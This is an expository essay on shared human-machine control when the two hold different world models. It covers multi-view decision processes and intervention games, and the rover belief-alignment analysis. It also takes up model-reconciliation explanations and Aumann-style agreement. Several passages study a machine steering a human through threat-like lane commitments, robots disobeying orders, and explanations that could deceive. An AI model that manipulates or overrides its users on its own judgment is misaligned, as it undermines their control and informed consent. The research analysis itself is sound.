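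Suppose the highway trip has an earlier leg, where the human chooses between a tunnel and a coast road. The tunnel is actually worth 4 but only 1 in the human's model, while the coast road is worth 2 both in reality and in the model. Both roads lead to the highway, where the car has sole control and the lanes have the same values as before. For simplicity, future rewards are not discounted.

If the car's choice of lane doesn't depend on the road, the human takes the coast road, because they expect nothing later to make up for the tunnel's lower immediate reward. The car's best choice is then the fast lane, for a total of 2 + 5 = 7. But suppose the car commits to taking the fast lane after the coast road, and the slow lane slightly more than half the time after the tunnel. The human then expects 2 + 2 = 4 from the coast road and just over 4 from the tunnel (1 now and just over 3 later), so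 they take the tunnel. The true total is just under 8.5, close to the joint optimum of 9.

This plan works partly as a threat, because the car makes the coast road less attractive by using the lane the human fears. The car and the human are both better off under the true model, but a passenger who understood the plan might reasonably object to it.

The best commitment is also hard to compute. Letchford and colleagues showed in 2012 that finding it is NP-hard in two-player games with differing goals, and any such game can be rewritten as a multi-view decision process. No known method therefore solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The human follower's problem is easy by comparison, because once the leader fixes a policy that depends only on the current state, the human faces an ordinary MDP.

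### Planning backwards from the last step

Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore use an approximation, which plans from the last step to the first:

1. At the last step, the value of each state to both agents is its reward.
2. One step earlier, compute for every state and every pair of actions what the pair is worth to each agent. Each agent's figure is the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged with that agent's own transition probabilities.
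3. For each action the human might take, find the random mixture of machine actions that is worth most to the machine, subject to the human finding that action at least as good as any alternative. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard methods solve quickly.
4. Keep the best of these solutions. It fixes both agents' behaviour in that state and gives the state a value for each of them.
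5. Repeat for the step before, until the first step.

On the single stretch of highway, one linear program covers the case where the human leaves the car alone. If q is the probability that the car takes the slow lane, the program maximises 5 − q subject to 2 + 2q ≥ 3, which gives q = 0.5 and a value of 4.5. A second program covers the human overriding the car to drive in the slow lane, which is worth 3 whatever the car does. A third covers overriding to drive in the fast lane, and it has no solution because the human would never do that. The algorithm keeps the first answer. At q = 0.5 the human does equally well by overriding or leaving the car alone, and the constraint counts this tie as leaving it alone, so a real car would need q slightly above 0.5.

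The method fails on the longer trip. It plans the highway first, where the car has sole control and so takes the fast lane. The human then chooses the coast road, and the total is 7, no better than the result of assuming agreement. At each step the algorithm chooses what is best from there on, so it cannot commit the machine to a later action that will not be best when the time comes. Game theorists call such a plan subgame perfect.

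A NIPS reviewer pointed out that the loss from this approximation has no known bound. Another reviewer doubted that backwards induction suits a problem as hard as a general-sum game, in which a later stage may have several equilibria with different values. Making the machine the leader removes part of this difficulty, because it can choose the solution it prefers. But two solutions may be equally good for the machine while one is better for the human, whose earlier decisions then depend on which solution the algorithm keeps. The same reviewer asked how a version without random choices could be close to optimal. On the single stretch of highway, that version gets 4 instead of nearly 4.5.

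### A highway and a leaking shelter

The experiments use what Dimitrakakis and colleagues call intervention games, in which the human can override the machine but incurs a penalty, here subtracted from the shared reward. Any MDP can become an intervention game this way. Both experiments run for 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

In the multilane highway, faster lanes carry a higher risk of accident. The human overestimates the true probability, which is small, by a factor of up to 50, and so prefers a slower lane than the best one. In the food and shelter game, an agent on a five-by-five grid looks for food that appears in one square of the top row, and has to keep returning to a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates how often moves, especially diagonal ones, go wrong.

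The paper compares six arrangements:

| Label | What the machine does | The human's model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | uses the true model | true |
| MIXED | uses the true model, knows the human's, may choose at random | wrong |
| PURE | the same, without random choices | wrong |
| STAT | repeats one of PURE's first 25 one-step policies throughout | wrong |
| NAIVE | uses the true model and assumes the human shares it | wrong |
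| HUMAN | uses the human's wrong model | wrong |

HUMAN is equivalent to giving the human full control at no override cost.

The experimenters varied the human's error while holding the cost parameter at 0.15 on the highway and 0.1 in the food and shelter game. They then varied the cost while holding the error at a factor of 25 on the highway and at 0.25 in the game. The three methods that know the human's model did considerably better than NAIVE and HUMAN. MIXED was slightly ahead of PURE and STAT, which were close to each other. All the arrangements in which the human has a wrong model fell further behind OPT as the error grew. As the cost rose, all except HUMAN came closer to OPT, because the human interfered less.

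At low override costs, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN. A machine with the true model was worse than no machine because it assumed that the human had the true model too. In the highway example, the human overrides a car that assumes agreement whenever the override cost c is below 2, and the pair ends up in the slow lane with 4 − c. A human in full control ends up in the same lane but gets 4. The human gives in only when c is above 2, and the pair then gets 5.

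The simulations are small, and one NIPS reviewer found them cursory and very hard to follow. On the highway, the cost parameter also sets the penalty for driving slowly, so those results can't be used to separate the effect of reluctance to override from the effect of slow lanes becoming less attractive. The theory doesn't provide an independent check either, because at an error factor of 25 the loss bound is uninformative unless the true accident probability per step is below about 1 in 1,800.

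The humans in both games are programs, but some evidence comes from real people. Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments by Altshuler and Sarne (2018) in which people seemed to misjudge an assistant because they didn't allow for how much chance affected its results. They also cite work by Elmalech and colleagues (2015) on systems that advise people, where suboptimal advice sometimes improved results because people found the optimal advice too hard to follow. The car makes the same compromise when it settles for the slow lane.

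### Learning the human's error from overrides

All the methods that did well in the 2017 work were given T₂ and the override cost. An earlier version, *Multi-view Sequential Games* by Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), reports that the machine can help even when its beliefs about the human are inaccurate. Çelikok and colleagues go further by having the machine learn both T₂ and the override cost while it acts.

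The experiment uses the food and shelter grid again. Food is worth 1, and each step with a collapsed shelter costs 0.1. Every move actually fails with probability 0.1, sending the agent to a random neighbouring square. The human thinks that straight moves fail with probability 0.1 + ε and diagonal ones with probability 0.1 + 2ε. The experiment sets ε to 0.45, the value at which the human did worst in the 2017 results. This error is extreme, since the human believes that more than half of straight moves fail and that diagonal moves always do.

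The human's override cost is 0.05, and the machine loses 0.2 each time the human overrides it. The machine starts with 1,200 candidate humans, made by combining 12 values of ε from 0 to 0.45 with 100 override costs from 0 to 0.5. It narrows them down as it did with the driver tempted by doughnuts.

The machine identified the human's model within about the first ten of 100 steps and could then predict which diagonal moves the human would allow. Its return was consistently higher than the human's when acting alone, and higher than that of a machine that ignored the human's model. As in the doughnut experiment, the human's true values lay within the range of the candidates.

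As on the trip to the vegan restaurant, the human sees only the proposed action, not the machine's policy, which removes some of the leader's options. On the stretch of highway, a random mixture of lanes no longer helps, because the human would override the car every time it proposed the fast lane, so the best the car can do is 4. Promises about later steps don't work either, because this human is machine-optimistic too. The machine can gain only through proposals that each look to the human like a small enough loss.

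Çelikok and colleagues also swapped the models, so that the human had the true probabilities and the machine overestimated the failures. A machine that ignored the human's model now did very badly, because the human often overrode it and each override reduced its reward by 0.2. The learning machine soon came close to the return of the human's own policy, which was the best possible. They describe this as the human teaching the machine through overrides.

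But the machine learned only about the human. Its own transition model stayed the same, so it still planned as if diagonal moves usually failed. It changed its proposals because it incurred a penalty, c_m, for each override. If c_m were zero, it would have had no incentive to stop making proposals that the human had to correct.

When both agents had the true model, a machine that ignored the human did slightly worse than the human alone, because its planning method was approximate. So even a machine with a correct model can benefit from letting the human overrule it.

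### Correcting the human's model

In all these experiments, the human keeps their false beliefs and the machine works around them. Some recent systems try to change the beliefs instead. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that shares control with its user. The robot has a model of each action's preconditions and effects, while the user has their own idea of what the robot can do. The robot tries to make the two agree, partly through explanation. If a user learned why the robot couldn't pick up a mug, the robot would no longer have to work around the user's false belief that it could.

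*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates where a person thinks objects are. If the person is wrong about an object's location, the robot tells them, provided a language model judges the object relevant to what they are doing. *BASIS* (2026) tests language models on requests based on a false belief. In one example, Python can't find a module, so a user asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The package is fine, but the wrong Python environment is active, so reinstalling it won't help. In both works, the false belief is about the current state of the world rather than T, but it leads to the same kind of false prediction about what an action will do.

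In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant infers the biased internal state of the person it is helping, and its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for intervening. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) doesn't model the person's beliefs. Its assistant estimates how likely they are to follow advice and advises them only in critical states. This requires less inference, but the assistant can't distinguish a driver who ignores advice out of habit from one who ignores it because they expect a crash.

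Other work assumes that the agents agree on T. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot share one transition function, and the robot is uncertain only about the human's goal. If a frightened driver overrode such a robot, the robot could explain the override only as a mistake or as a preference for driving slowly.

### Whose model is right

A machine that corrects people needs to know when they are wrong. The robot that tells people about misplaced objects compares its estimate of what a person believes with its own belief. If the robot is wrong about a mug's location, it will correct someone who was right. The 2017 model has the same weakness, because it defines the leader as the agent with the true transition probabilities. None of the three NIPS reviewers objected to this, though one said that discrete states and actions were too far from real driving.

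If the human is right about the highway, the fast lane is really worth 2 and the car's half-and-half mixture is worth 3, while a human in full control would get 4. The algorithm steers the pair just as effectively when the leader is mistaken, but to a worse result.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that is uncertain about what a human values, and a human who sometimes gives poor orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot does better if it sometimes disobeys, and in the long run it gains more from disobeying when the human is less rational.

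This result depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, each action has ten features and the human's reward is a weighted sum of them. A robot missing some of these features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model, and towards obedience.

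They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it estimates the human's values from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot that has the right features and uses their estimation method would nearly always choose the same action. If the robot would often have chosen differently, it is probably missing something and should continue to obey. In simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features without worsening those of the others.

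A machine learning a human's transition model could use a similar test. If the human's overrides fit none of its 1,200 candidates, the machine could take this as a sign that it had misunderstood the task, and stop steering. When the set of candidates is poor, Çelikok and colleagues suggest adding new ones by slightly changing the old. This may find a better model of the human, but it doesn't make the machine check its own model of the world.

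The agents could also learn from experience which of them is right. On the grid, a few successful diagonal moves would show that such moves don't always fail. The simulated human sees them succeed but learns nothing from them, which is implausible for a real person.

The rarer accidents are, the more safe driving it takes to correct an overestimate of their probability. If one agent thinks the probability is 0.05 and the other 0.2, 14 safe trips favour the lower figure by about 11 to 1. If the figures are 1 in 10,000 and 25 in 10,000, it takes about 960 safe steps to favour the lower one by 10 to 1. A driver who always overrides the car to leave the fast lane never collects this evidence. When people avoid something unnecessarily because they overestimate its danger, psychologists call it maladaptive avoidance. If the car gets the driver to accept a little more risk than they wanted, the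 driver could find out whether their own estimate or the car's was wrong.

The human's power to override limits the damage a mistaken machine can do. A human who follows the override rule never allows a proposal that loses more than the override cost, c, by their own model, and overriding loses exactly c. So if the human's model is true, their total discounted loss is at most c/(1 − λ). With an override cost of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 1 point. A higher override cost weakens this protection, but it improved the results in the 2017 experiments, where the machine was always right. A designer who can make the controls easier or harder to take over therefore has to judge which agent is more likely to be wrong and how bad its mistakes would be.

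## A rover whose operator distrusts its sensor: different observation models

In the doughnut and highway examples, both agents could see the state of the world. When part of the state is hidden, two agents can take the same actions and see the same things but still disagree about the current state. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem. It can arise when the agents have different transition or observation models, or when they update their beliefs differently, for example if one agent only approximates Bayes' rule.

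The example is RockSample, a standard test problem for POMDP planners. A rover earns a reward for each good rock it picks up and a penalty for each bad one. It knows where it is and where the rocks are, but not which ones are good. It can measure a rock from anywhere on the map, but the reading is certain only when the rover is on top of the rock and gets noisier with distance. The human and the machine see the same readings and agree on the rewards, the criterion and the effects of every action. They differ only in the observation model, O. The machine thinks, correctly, that the sensor works well from far away, while the human thinks it barely works.

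The rover plans to measure every rock from the starting corner and drive only to the good ones, while its operator wants to drive to every rock and measure it from on top before deciding.

### What one reading does to two beliefs

For example, suppose a rock is ten steps away and equally likely to be good or bad. The machine thinks a reading from that distance is right 95 per cent of the time, and the human thinks 55 per cent. After n "good" readings in a row, an agent that assumes an accuracy of p believes the rock is good with probability pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ). The last column of the table gives the gap between the two beliefs, using a measure defined later.

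| "Good" readings in a row | Machine's belief | Human's belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 15 | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After one reading, the machine drives to the rock and proposes to pick it up. Suppose that picking up a bad rock loses 10 points and each step loses 1. Measuring the rock from on top would take one step and remove all doubt. Under the machine's model, picking it up unchecked has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, which is less than the 1 point lost by checking. Under the human's model, the expected loss is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points, which is 3.5 more than checking first. By the override rule from the doughnut example, the human blocks the pick-up unless the penalty for overriding is at least 3.5 points.

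The machine could try to persuade the human by measuring the rock repeatedly before it sets out. The human needs 15 "good" readings in a row to reach a belief of 0.95 that the rock is good. A "bad" reading cancels a "good" one, and the real sensor is wrong one time in twenty, so a lead of 15 takes about 17 readings on average. The human would stop insisting on a check at 0.9, which takes 11 "good" readings in a row. With an override cost of 1, they would stop at 0.8, which takes 7. By comparison, driving to the rock and measuring it there takes 11 steps.

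For a good rock, this kind of persuasion never saves time, because the rover has to drive there anyway and both plans need one reading and one drive. The machine's plan saves time only on bad rocks, which it skips after one reading but the human insists on visiting. Fifteen "bad" readings would convince the human that a rock was bad, but taking them takes longer than visiting the rock, unless the rover has to drive all the way back afterwards. Five rocks would need 75 readings. Çelikok and colleagues also point out that convincing the human this way can take longer than visiting every rock.

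A compromise would be to drive part of the way and measure from there. In the usual version of RockSample, the accuracy at distance d is ½(1 + 2^(−d/d₀)), and a d₀ of 3 matches the human's 55 per cent at ten steps. Under that formula, the quickest way to raise the human's confidence to 0.95 is to stop anywhere from two to six steps from the rock. The drive and the readings then take 10 steps in total, one fewer than going the whole way.

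### Why driving around doesn't help

To see how the two steps of a belief update, prediction and observation, each change the gap between the machine's belief bₘ and the human's belief bₕ, Çelikok and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K = Σₛ bₘ(s) log(bₘ(s) / bₕ(s))

K is zero when the beliefs are equal and large when states that are likely under the machine's belief have low probability under the human's. The gaps in the table use natural logarithms.

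Prediction can shrink the gap if the world is random enough. The minimal mixing rate, α, measures this randomness. For each pair of present states, we add up, over all next states, the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching that next state. The lowest total for any pair is α. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the present one, and 0 if some two present states can never lead to the same next state. Boyen and Koller proved in 1998 that prediction leaves a gap of at most (1 − α)K.

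Suppose someone swapped the rock for a random new one with probability 0.1 at every step. The rock at the next step would be good with probability 0.95 if the current one were good and 0.05 if it were bad, so α would be 0.1. A gap of 0.41 would fall to at most 0.37 in one step, because the rock the agents had evidence about might have been replaced.

Nobody swaps the rocks in RockSample, so α is 0, and Boyen and Koller's result shows only that prediction doesn't widen the gap. Çelikok and colleagues add a lemma for this case, which shows that prediction leaves the gap unchanged if every action is deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. Such an action relabels the states in the same way for both agents, so K has the same terms in a different order. When the rover moves, its position changes, which both agents know, and the rocks stay as they are, so driving doesn't bring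 the agents' beliefs closer together.

An action can narrow the gap between the agents' beliefs if it sends different states to the same next state. For example, if the rover crushed the rock, whether good or bad, the agents would have nothing left to disagree about. Merging states is necessary to narrow the gap but not sufficient, because it has no effect if the agents already agree on the relative probabilities of the merged states.

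### The belief alignment theorem

The theorem adds the observation. It assumes that the agents share the true transition probabilities, that the machine's sensor model is correct, and that the pair follows a fixed policy. The expected gap after the next action and reading, E[K′], then satisfies

E[K′] ≤ (1 − α)K + 3v√ε − (vK / (√2 log(1/μ)))²

The first term is the prediction step. In the second term, v is the value of observation, a measure from Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007) of how well readings distinguish the states. Let M be the matrix of reading probabilities, with one column per state. Then v is the smallest sum of the absolute values of the entries of Mx, over all vectors x whose entries have absolute values that sum to 1. It is 0 if some change in belief would not change the expected readings, and 1 if the readings determine the state. For a single rock and a sensor with accuracy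 p, v is 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for the rover's sensor.

The human's error is ε, an upper limit on the divergence between the true reading probabilities and the human's for any state and action. In the example, ε is 0.41. The second term therefore allows for the harm from readings the human misinterprets.

The third term is the benefit of readings, which pull both beliefs towards the truth, and it grows with the gap. Both agents give every state a probability of at least μ, and the benefit shrinks as μ does. A reading taken on top of a rock has no error, so it can leave one state with probability zero. No positive μ exists in that case, and the theorem doesn't apply.

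With α at 0, the theorem guarantees a smaller gap only if the third term is larger than the second. K can't exceed log(1/μ), so the third term is at most v²/2, and ε has to be below v²/36. For the rover's sensor, v²/36 is 0.0225, so the human would have to think the sensor is right at least 89 per cent of the time. For a human who thinks 55 per cent, the second term is 1.73 and the third is at most 0.41, so the bound allows the gap to grow at every step. A human who thinks the sensor is even slightly better than chance will still eventually agree with the machine if the readings continue, but a worst-case bound for one step can't show this.

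The inequality also fails in some cases that the theorem is meant to cover. One such case swaps the two accuracies, so that the sensor is right 55 per cent of the time, the machine knows this, and the human thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time. Both start from even odds. A "good" reading takes the machine to 0.55 and the human to 0.95, a gap of 0.69. A "bad" reading takes them to 0.45 and 0.05, which gives the same gap. But v is now 0.1 and ε is 0.69, so the right-hand side is only 0.25.

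The error comes from a result that the proof takes from Even-Dar and colleagues, at least in the form that Çelikok and colleagues quote. The result sets a lower limit on how much the agents' predictions of the next reading differ. Here both agents expect a "good" reading with probability 0.5, so their predictions don't differ, yet the formula gives a lower limit of 0.44. The inequality holds for the rover's accurate sensor but can fail for an operator who trusts a poor sensor too much.

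Çelikok and colleagues conclude that when the dynamics are deterministic, the machine can align beliefs only by getting more measurements made. This takes time, which could make it impossible to help in some tasks. The hand calculation supports their conclusion, but it also shows that the first readings push the beliefs apart. If the rover had time for only two measurements, the agents' beliefs would end up further apart than if it had made none. Çelikok and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and they ran no experiment on it.

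The analysis also assumes that the operator never changes their mind about the sensor. A sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time is about 11 times as likely to give five identical readings in a row as one that is right 55 per cent of the time, so such a run should surprise an operator who believes the lower figure. An operator who learned from this would need far fewer than 15 readings. But a sensor stuck on "good" would also give five identical readings. To rule that out, the rover would have to measure some rocks from a distance, then drive to them and check whether the readings were right.

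### Telling instead of showing

The machine could also tell the human how good the sensor is. Researchers in automated planning have formalized this kind of explanation as model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts with a robot's model, a human's model, and a plan that is optimal in the first but not in the second. An explanation is a set of changes to the human's model, all consistent with the robot's, that bring the plan closer to optimal in the updated model. If the changes make the plan optimal, the explanation is complete.

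The method uses classical planning, in which actions have deterministic effects. A model is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The algorithm starts from the human's model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first, working out the best plan for each corrected model. It stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, and that set of corrections is the smallest complete explanation.

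One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that can topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. It has to tuck its arm and crouch before moving, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The human knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. The smallest complete explanation is one statement, that moving requires a tucked arm.

This explanation stops working if the human later learns that moving also requires a crouch. They don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which remains valid after any further correction to the human's model. For Fetch, it states that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a crouch.

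In tests on block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanations had two or three statements and the monotonic ones had three to five. On one problem, finding a complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The rover could avoid a long series of measurements by telling the human that its sensor is right nine times in ten at this distance. If the human believed this, a single "good" reading would raise their belief in "good" to 0.9, and they would allow the pick-up. The 2017 method does not cover this kind of explanation because its models contain no sensor accuracies. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) cites an extension to MDPs in which the models differ in transition probabilities, rewards and discount factors, but an MDP has no observation model to correct.

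The operator also has to believe the explanation, and one who has seen the sensor fail may not accept the rover's claim that the sensor is accurate. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a human who negotiates instead of accepting the explanation. They also point out that a planner could use explanations to deceive people if the explanations didn't have to match the robot's own model.

### Agreement that hides a difference

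The 2017 method assumes that the robot already has the human's model. Dung and Son drop this assumption and let the robot learn about the model through a dialogue. The robot proposes a plan with an explanation, and if the human objects, it tries again.

In their example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot plans to lift a off b, put it down, pick up b and stack it on a. The human's model lacks three facts: stacking a block requires holding it, picking up a block requires that nothing is on top of it, and lifting one block off another requires that the first is on the second. So the human thinks one action, stacking b on a, is enough. The robot replies that it would have to be holding b. The human then proposes picking up b first, and the robot replies that a is on top of it. The human then agrees with the robot's plan.

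But the human still has the wrong model of lifting, and the robot can't detect this until they face a different task, in which a is on b, b is on c, and the goal is to have c on b. The human now proposes to lift a off c, although a is on b. Once the robot has corrected this too, the models are the same.

The same thing could happen with the rover. An operator who accepts that the sensor is reliable at ten steps may allow every pick-up on a small map and still think the sensor is useless at twenty. Further explanation takes time, so if this is their only task together, it makes sense for the robot to stop explaining once the human agrees. If they will work together for months, the remaining differences matter more, which favors the monotonic explanations.

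When the human's model is unknown, another approach is to find one explanation that works for every model the person might have. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes these conformant explanations and notes that the early methods for both known and unknown models consider only optimal plans. An explanation that worked for every sceptical operator of the rover would have to give a figure for the sensor's accuracy, because "better than you think" would not be enough for someone who thought the sensor was no better than chance.

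*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that aims instead to help a person understand a decision from the machine's point of view, whether or not they agree with it. The person can question and refute the machine's arguments, and the dialogue ends when they have no more questions or counterarguments. This wouldn't be enough for the rover, because an operator who understood the machine's reasoning but still distrusted the sensor would continue to block the pick-up.

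### Explanations and people

In an empirical study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) looked at how people themselves explain plans. Participants played a robot in a disaster area and justified their route by marking corrections on a teammate's out-of-date map. One group of 12 mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another group of 10, told to give as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. So people can give minimal explanations, but don't necessarily do so unprompted. Participants were also more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added explanations in their own words. The groups were small, and a teammate could simply accept a correction to the map, but not a claim about a sensor's accuracy.

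*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes a system that estimates a person's model from an argument with them. In the study, an assistant argued about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose a counterargument and ranked four views of the venue. The system treats the ratings as distorted probabilities, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and it fits the distortion to each person. Tang and colleagues report that, on data from 184 people, the system estimated people's models better than earlier argument-based methods. An estimate like this could help the rover choose an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation would work.

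In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people lost trust in a robot after something it did. Among those who received an explanation, trust recovered to a mean score of 7.89, close to its earlier level. Among the others, it recovered to 6.21. But an operator's trust in a rover can recover without their model of its sensor being corrected. They might allow the pick-up because they had come to rely on the rover, while still thinking the sensor was poor. They would then also be likely to allow pick-ups that the rover was wrong about.

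In some systems, the robot and the user can each correct the other's model. The robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* changes its model if the user tells it, for example, that the microwave is open. The researchers tested it on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. Its explanations were right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79 per cent of the time when an action's precondition was missing. Many of the errors came from unusual names in its database, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name, and adding a dictionary of such names raised the 79 per cent to 92. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. A paper on two-way reconciliation in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025)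 proposes an experiment to measure whether the human's and robot's models become more accurate and more alike, but reports no results.

The assistive robot accepts corrections only about the scene in front of it, such as where a mug is. A sensor's reliability is a more general fact, and either the operator or the rover could be wrong about it. A few trips to compare distant readings with ones that are certain would give better evidence than what either of them claims.

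## Robots and language-model agents that have seen different things

Even if the rover and its operator agreed about how accurate the sensor was, they could still disagree about a rock if each had taken readings that the other hadn't seen. They would then have the same reward function, optimality criterion and model of the world, and differ only in their evidence. This should be the easiest disagreement to resolve, because they only have to share their readings.

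The operator and the machine may only need to exchange their probabilities, not their readings. Suppose the rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reading is right 80 per cent of the time. The operator has two "good" readings and believes with probability 0.94 that the rock is good. The machine has one "bad" reading and puts the probability at 0.2. If the operator reports only 0.94, the machine can work out that the operator has seen two more "good" readings than "bad" ones, combine this with its own reading, and arrive at 0.8. The operator can do the same with the machine's 0.2 and also arrive at 0.8.

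### Why the disagreement can't last

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A prior is the probabilities a person assigns before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign to an event afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

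To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between the two people, including their posteriors for event A, q₁ and q₂. The first person would have the posterior q₁ after seeing anything compatible with M. The probability of A given M alone is an average of those posteriors, so it is also q₁. By the same argument, it equals q₂ for the second person. The two people have the same prior, so they assign the same probability to A given M, and q₁ equals q₂.

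The common prior has to cover both the state of the world and how likely each sensor reading is in each state. An operator who distrusts the sensor therefore has a different prior from the machine, even if both start from even odds on every rock, so the two could tell each other their beliefs and still disagree.

Two agents with the same reward function and criterion can still want different actions after a long conversation for only a few reasons. They may have different priors or models, or their communication may be too incomplete for their posteriors to become common knowledge. Otherwise, at least one of them isn't updating by Bayes' rule or isn't finding the best action for its belief.

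In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Cowen and Hanson describe another person's opinion as a summary of everything that person knows, powerful enough to remove any disagreement due to differing information. They add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions. But people can agree without sharing what they know. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the probability at 0.5 and knows that the other does too, so they agree. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

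### Robots that allow for data they haven't seen

Unshared observations can lead two robots to waste their time even when they coordinate perfectly. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives the example of two robots looking for fires. Each has looked at its own cell of the map and is nearly sure the cell is empty, but hasn't told the other. Each is most uncertain about the cell where the other robot is, so both choose the joint action in which they swap places. Together they already have good evidence about both cells, and if they had pooled it, both would have moved down to look at a third cell.

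The robots have the same prior, transition probabilities, observation model and reward, and they know each other's positions and actions. Only some of the readings are private. In Shimron and Indelman's method, each robot goes through every set of readings the other might have and computes what both would do if they had all the data.

In a made-up example, two robots must travel together, either to the cell on the right or the cell below. The cell below has a fire with probability 0.8. The cell on the right started at even odds of having a fire, and each robot has one private reading of it that is right 75 per cent of the time. The robots are rewarded for reducing uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. With these figures, the more uncertain cell is the better one to visit.

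| Cell and evidence | Probability of fire | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Right, after one "empty" | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Right, after two "empty" | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Right, after one "empty" and one "fire" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A robot that has read "empty" and uses only its own data goes right, because 0.81 is more than 0.72. But the other robot has also read "empty" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, and in that case the right-hand cell drops to 0.47 and going down is better. If the other robot has read "fire", going right is better. So going down is the best joint action with probability 0.625.

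The robot takes the action most likely to be best if the probability that it is best exceeds 1 − ε, a threshold the designer sets. Otherwise it communicates. With ε at 0.4, the threshold is 0.6, so the robot goes down. With ε at 0.3, the threshold would be 0.7, so it would ask for the other robot's reading.

Next, the robot predicts whether the other will choose the same action. For each reading the other might have, it repeats the calculation from the other's side, treating its own reading as unknown. In this example, the best action is to go down in every case. Even a robot that has read "fire" expects the other to have read "fire" with probability 0.625, which would also leave the right-hand cell fairly certain, so it goes down too. Both robots are therefore certain to choose the same joint action without communicating. Two robots that used only their own data would also match every time,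 but they would both go right, which has only a 0.375 probability of being best.

So the robots can agree on an action even when their beliefs differ, but they need to know that they have the same prior, sensors and procedure. Each can then work out what the other would do.

Shimron and Indelman multiply the probability that an action is best by the probability that the other robot will choose it, and treat the product as the probability that both robots choose the best joint action. Multiplying is correct if the two events are independent, but both depend on what the other robot has seen. For example, if both happened exactly when the other robot had read "empty", and it had read "empty" with probability 0.8, the probability of both would be 0.8, but the product would be 0.64. The formula is correct when both probabilities are 1.

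Choosing the action most likely to be best can also be a mistake when the stakes are uneven. An action could be slightly better than the alternative in six cases out of ten and much worse in the other four. The robot would still take it if ε were 0.5.

### When sharing is still worth it

Even after the robots have settled on the best joint action, they may gain by sharing data, since each still has only part of the evidence about where the fires are. Each robot estimates how much its expected return would change if it had the other's readings. It averages the size of this change over the readings the other might have, then divides by the return it expects now. If the result is above a second threshold, δ, the robots share. The paper's formal definition has this backwards, with the robots sharing when the result is below δ, but the experiments use the rule described here.

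In the experiments, each robot had a sensor that was right 75 per cent of the time. The smaller experiment used a two-by-two grid, and each robot had one "empty" reading of the right-hand cell that it had not shared. As in the hand calculation, robots that used only their own data went right, while those using the new method went down, as they would have with full sharing. When calculated using all the data, the return was −1.31 for the new method and −1.37 for the alternatives, where 0 would mean no uncertainty was left.

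But on one robot's own data, going down without sharing looked slightly worse (−1.55 against −1.53). The robot chose the action that was probably best given evidence neither robot had in full, over the one that seemed best on its own evidence. With a lower δ, the robots shared their readings and the figure improved to −1.36.

The larger experiment uses a four-by-four grid, with two unshared readings per robot and four rounds of planning.

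| Planner | Rounds with mismatched choices | Rounds with communication | Return, judged by all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 0% | 100% | −7.44 ± 0.40 |
| No communication | 50% | 0% | −7.57 ± 0.49 |
| Earlier method, which checks only that the choices match | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 ± 0.46 |
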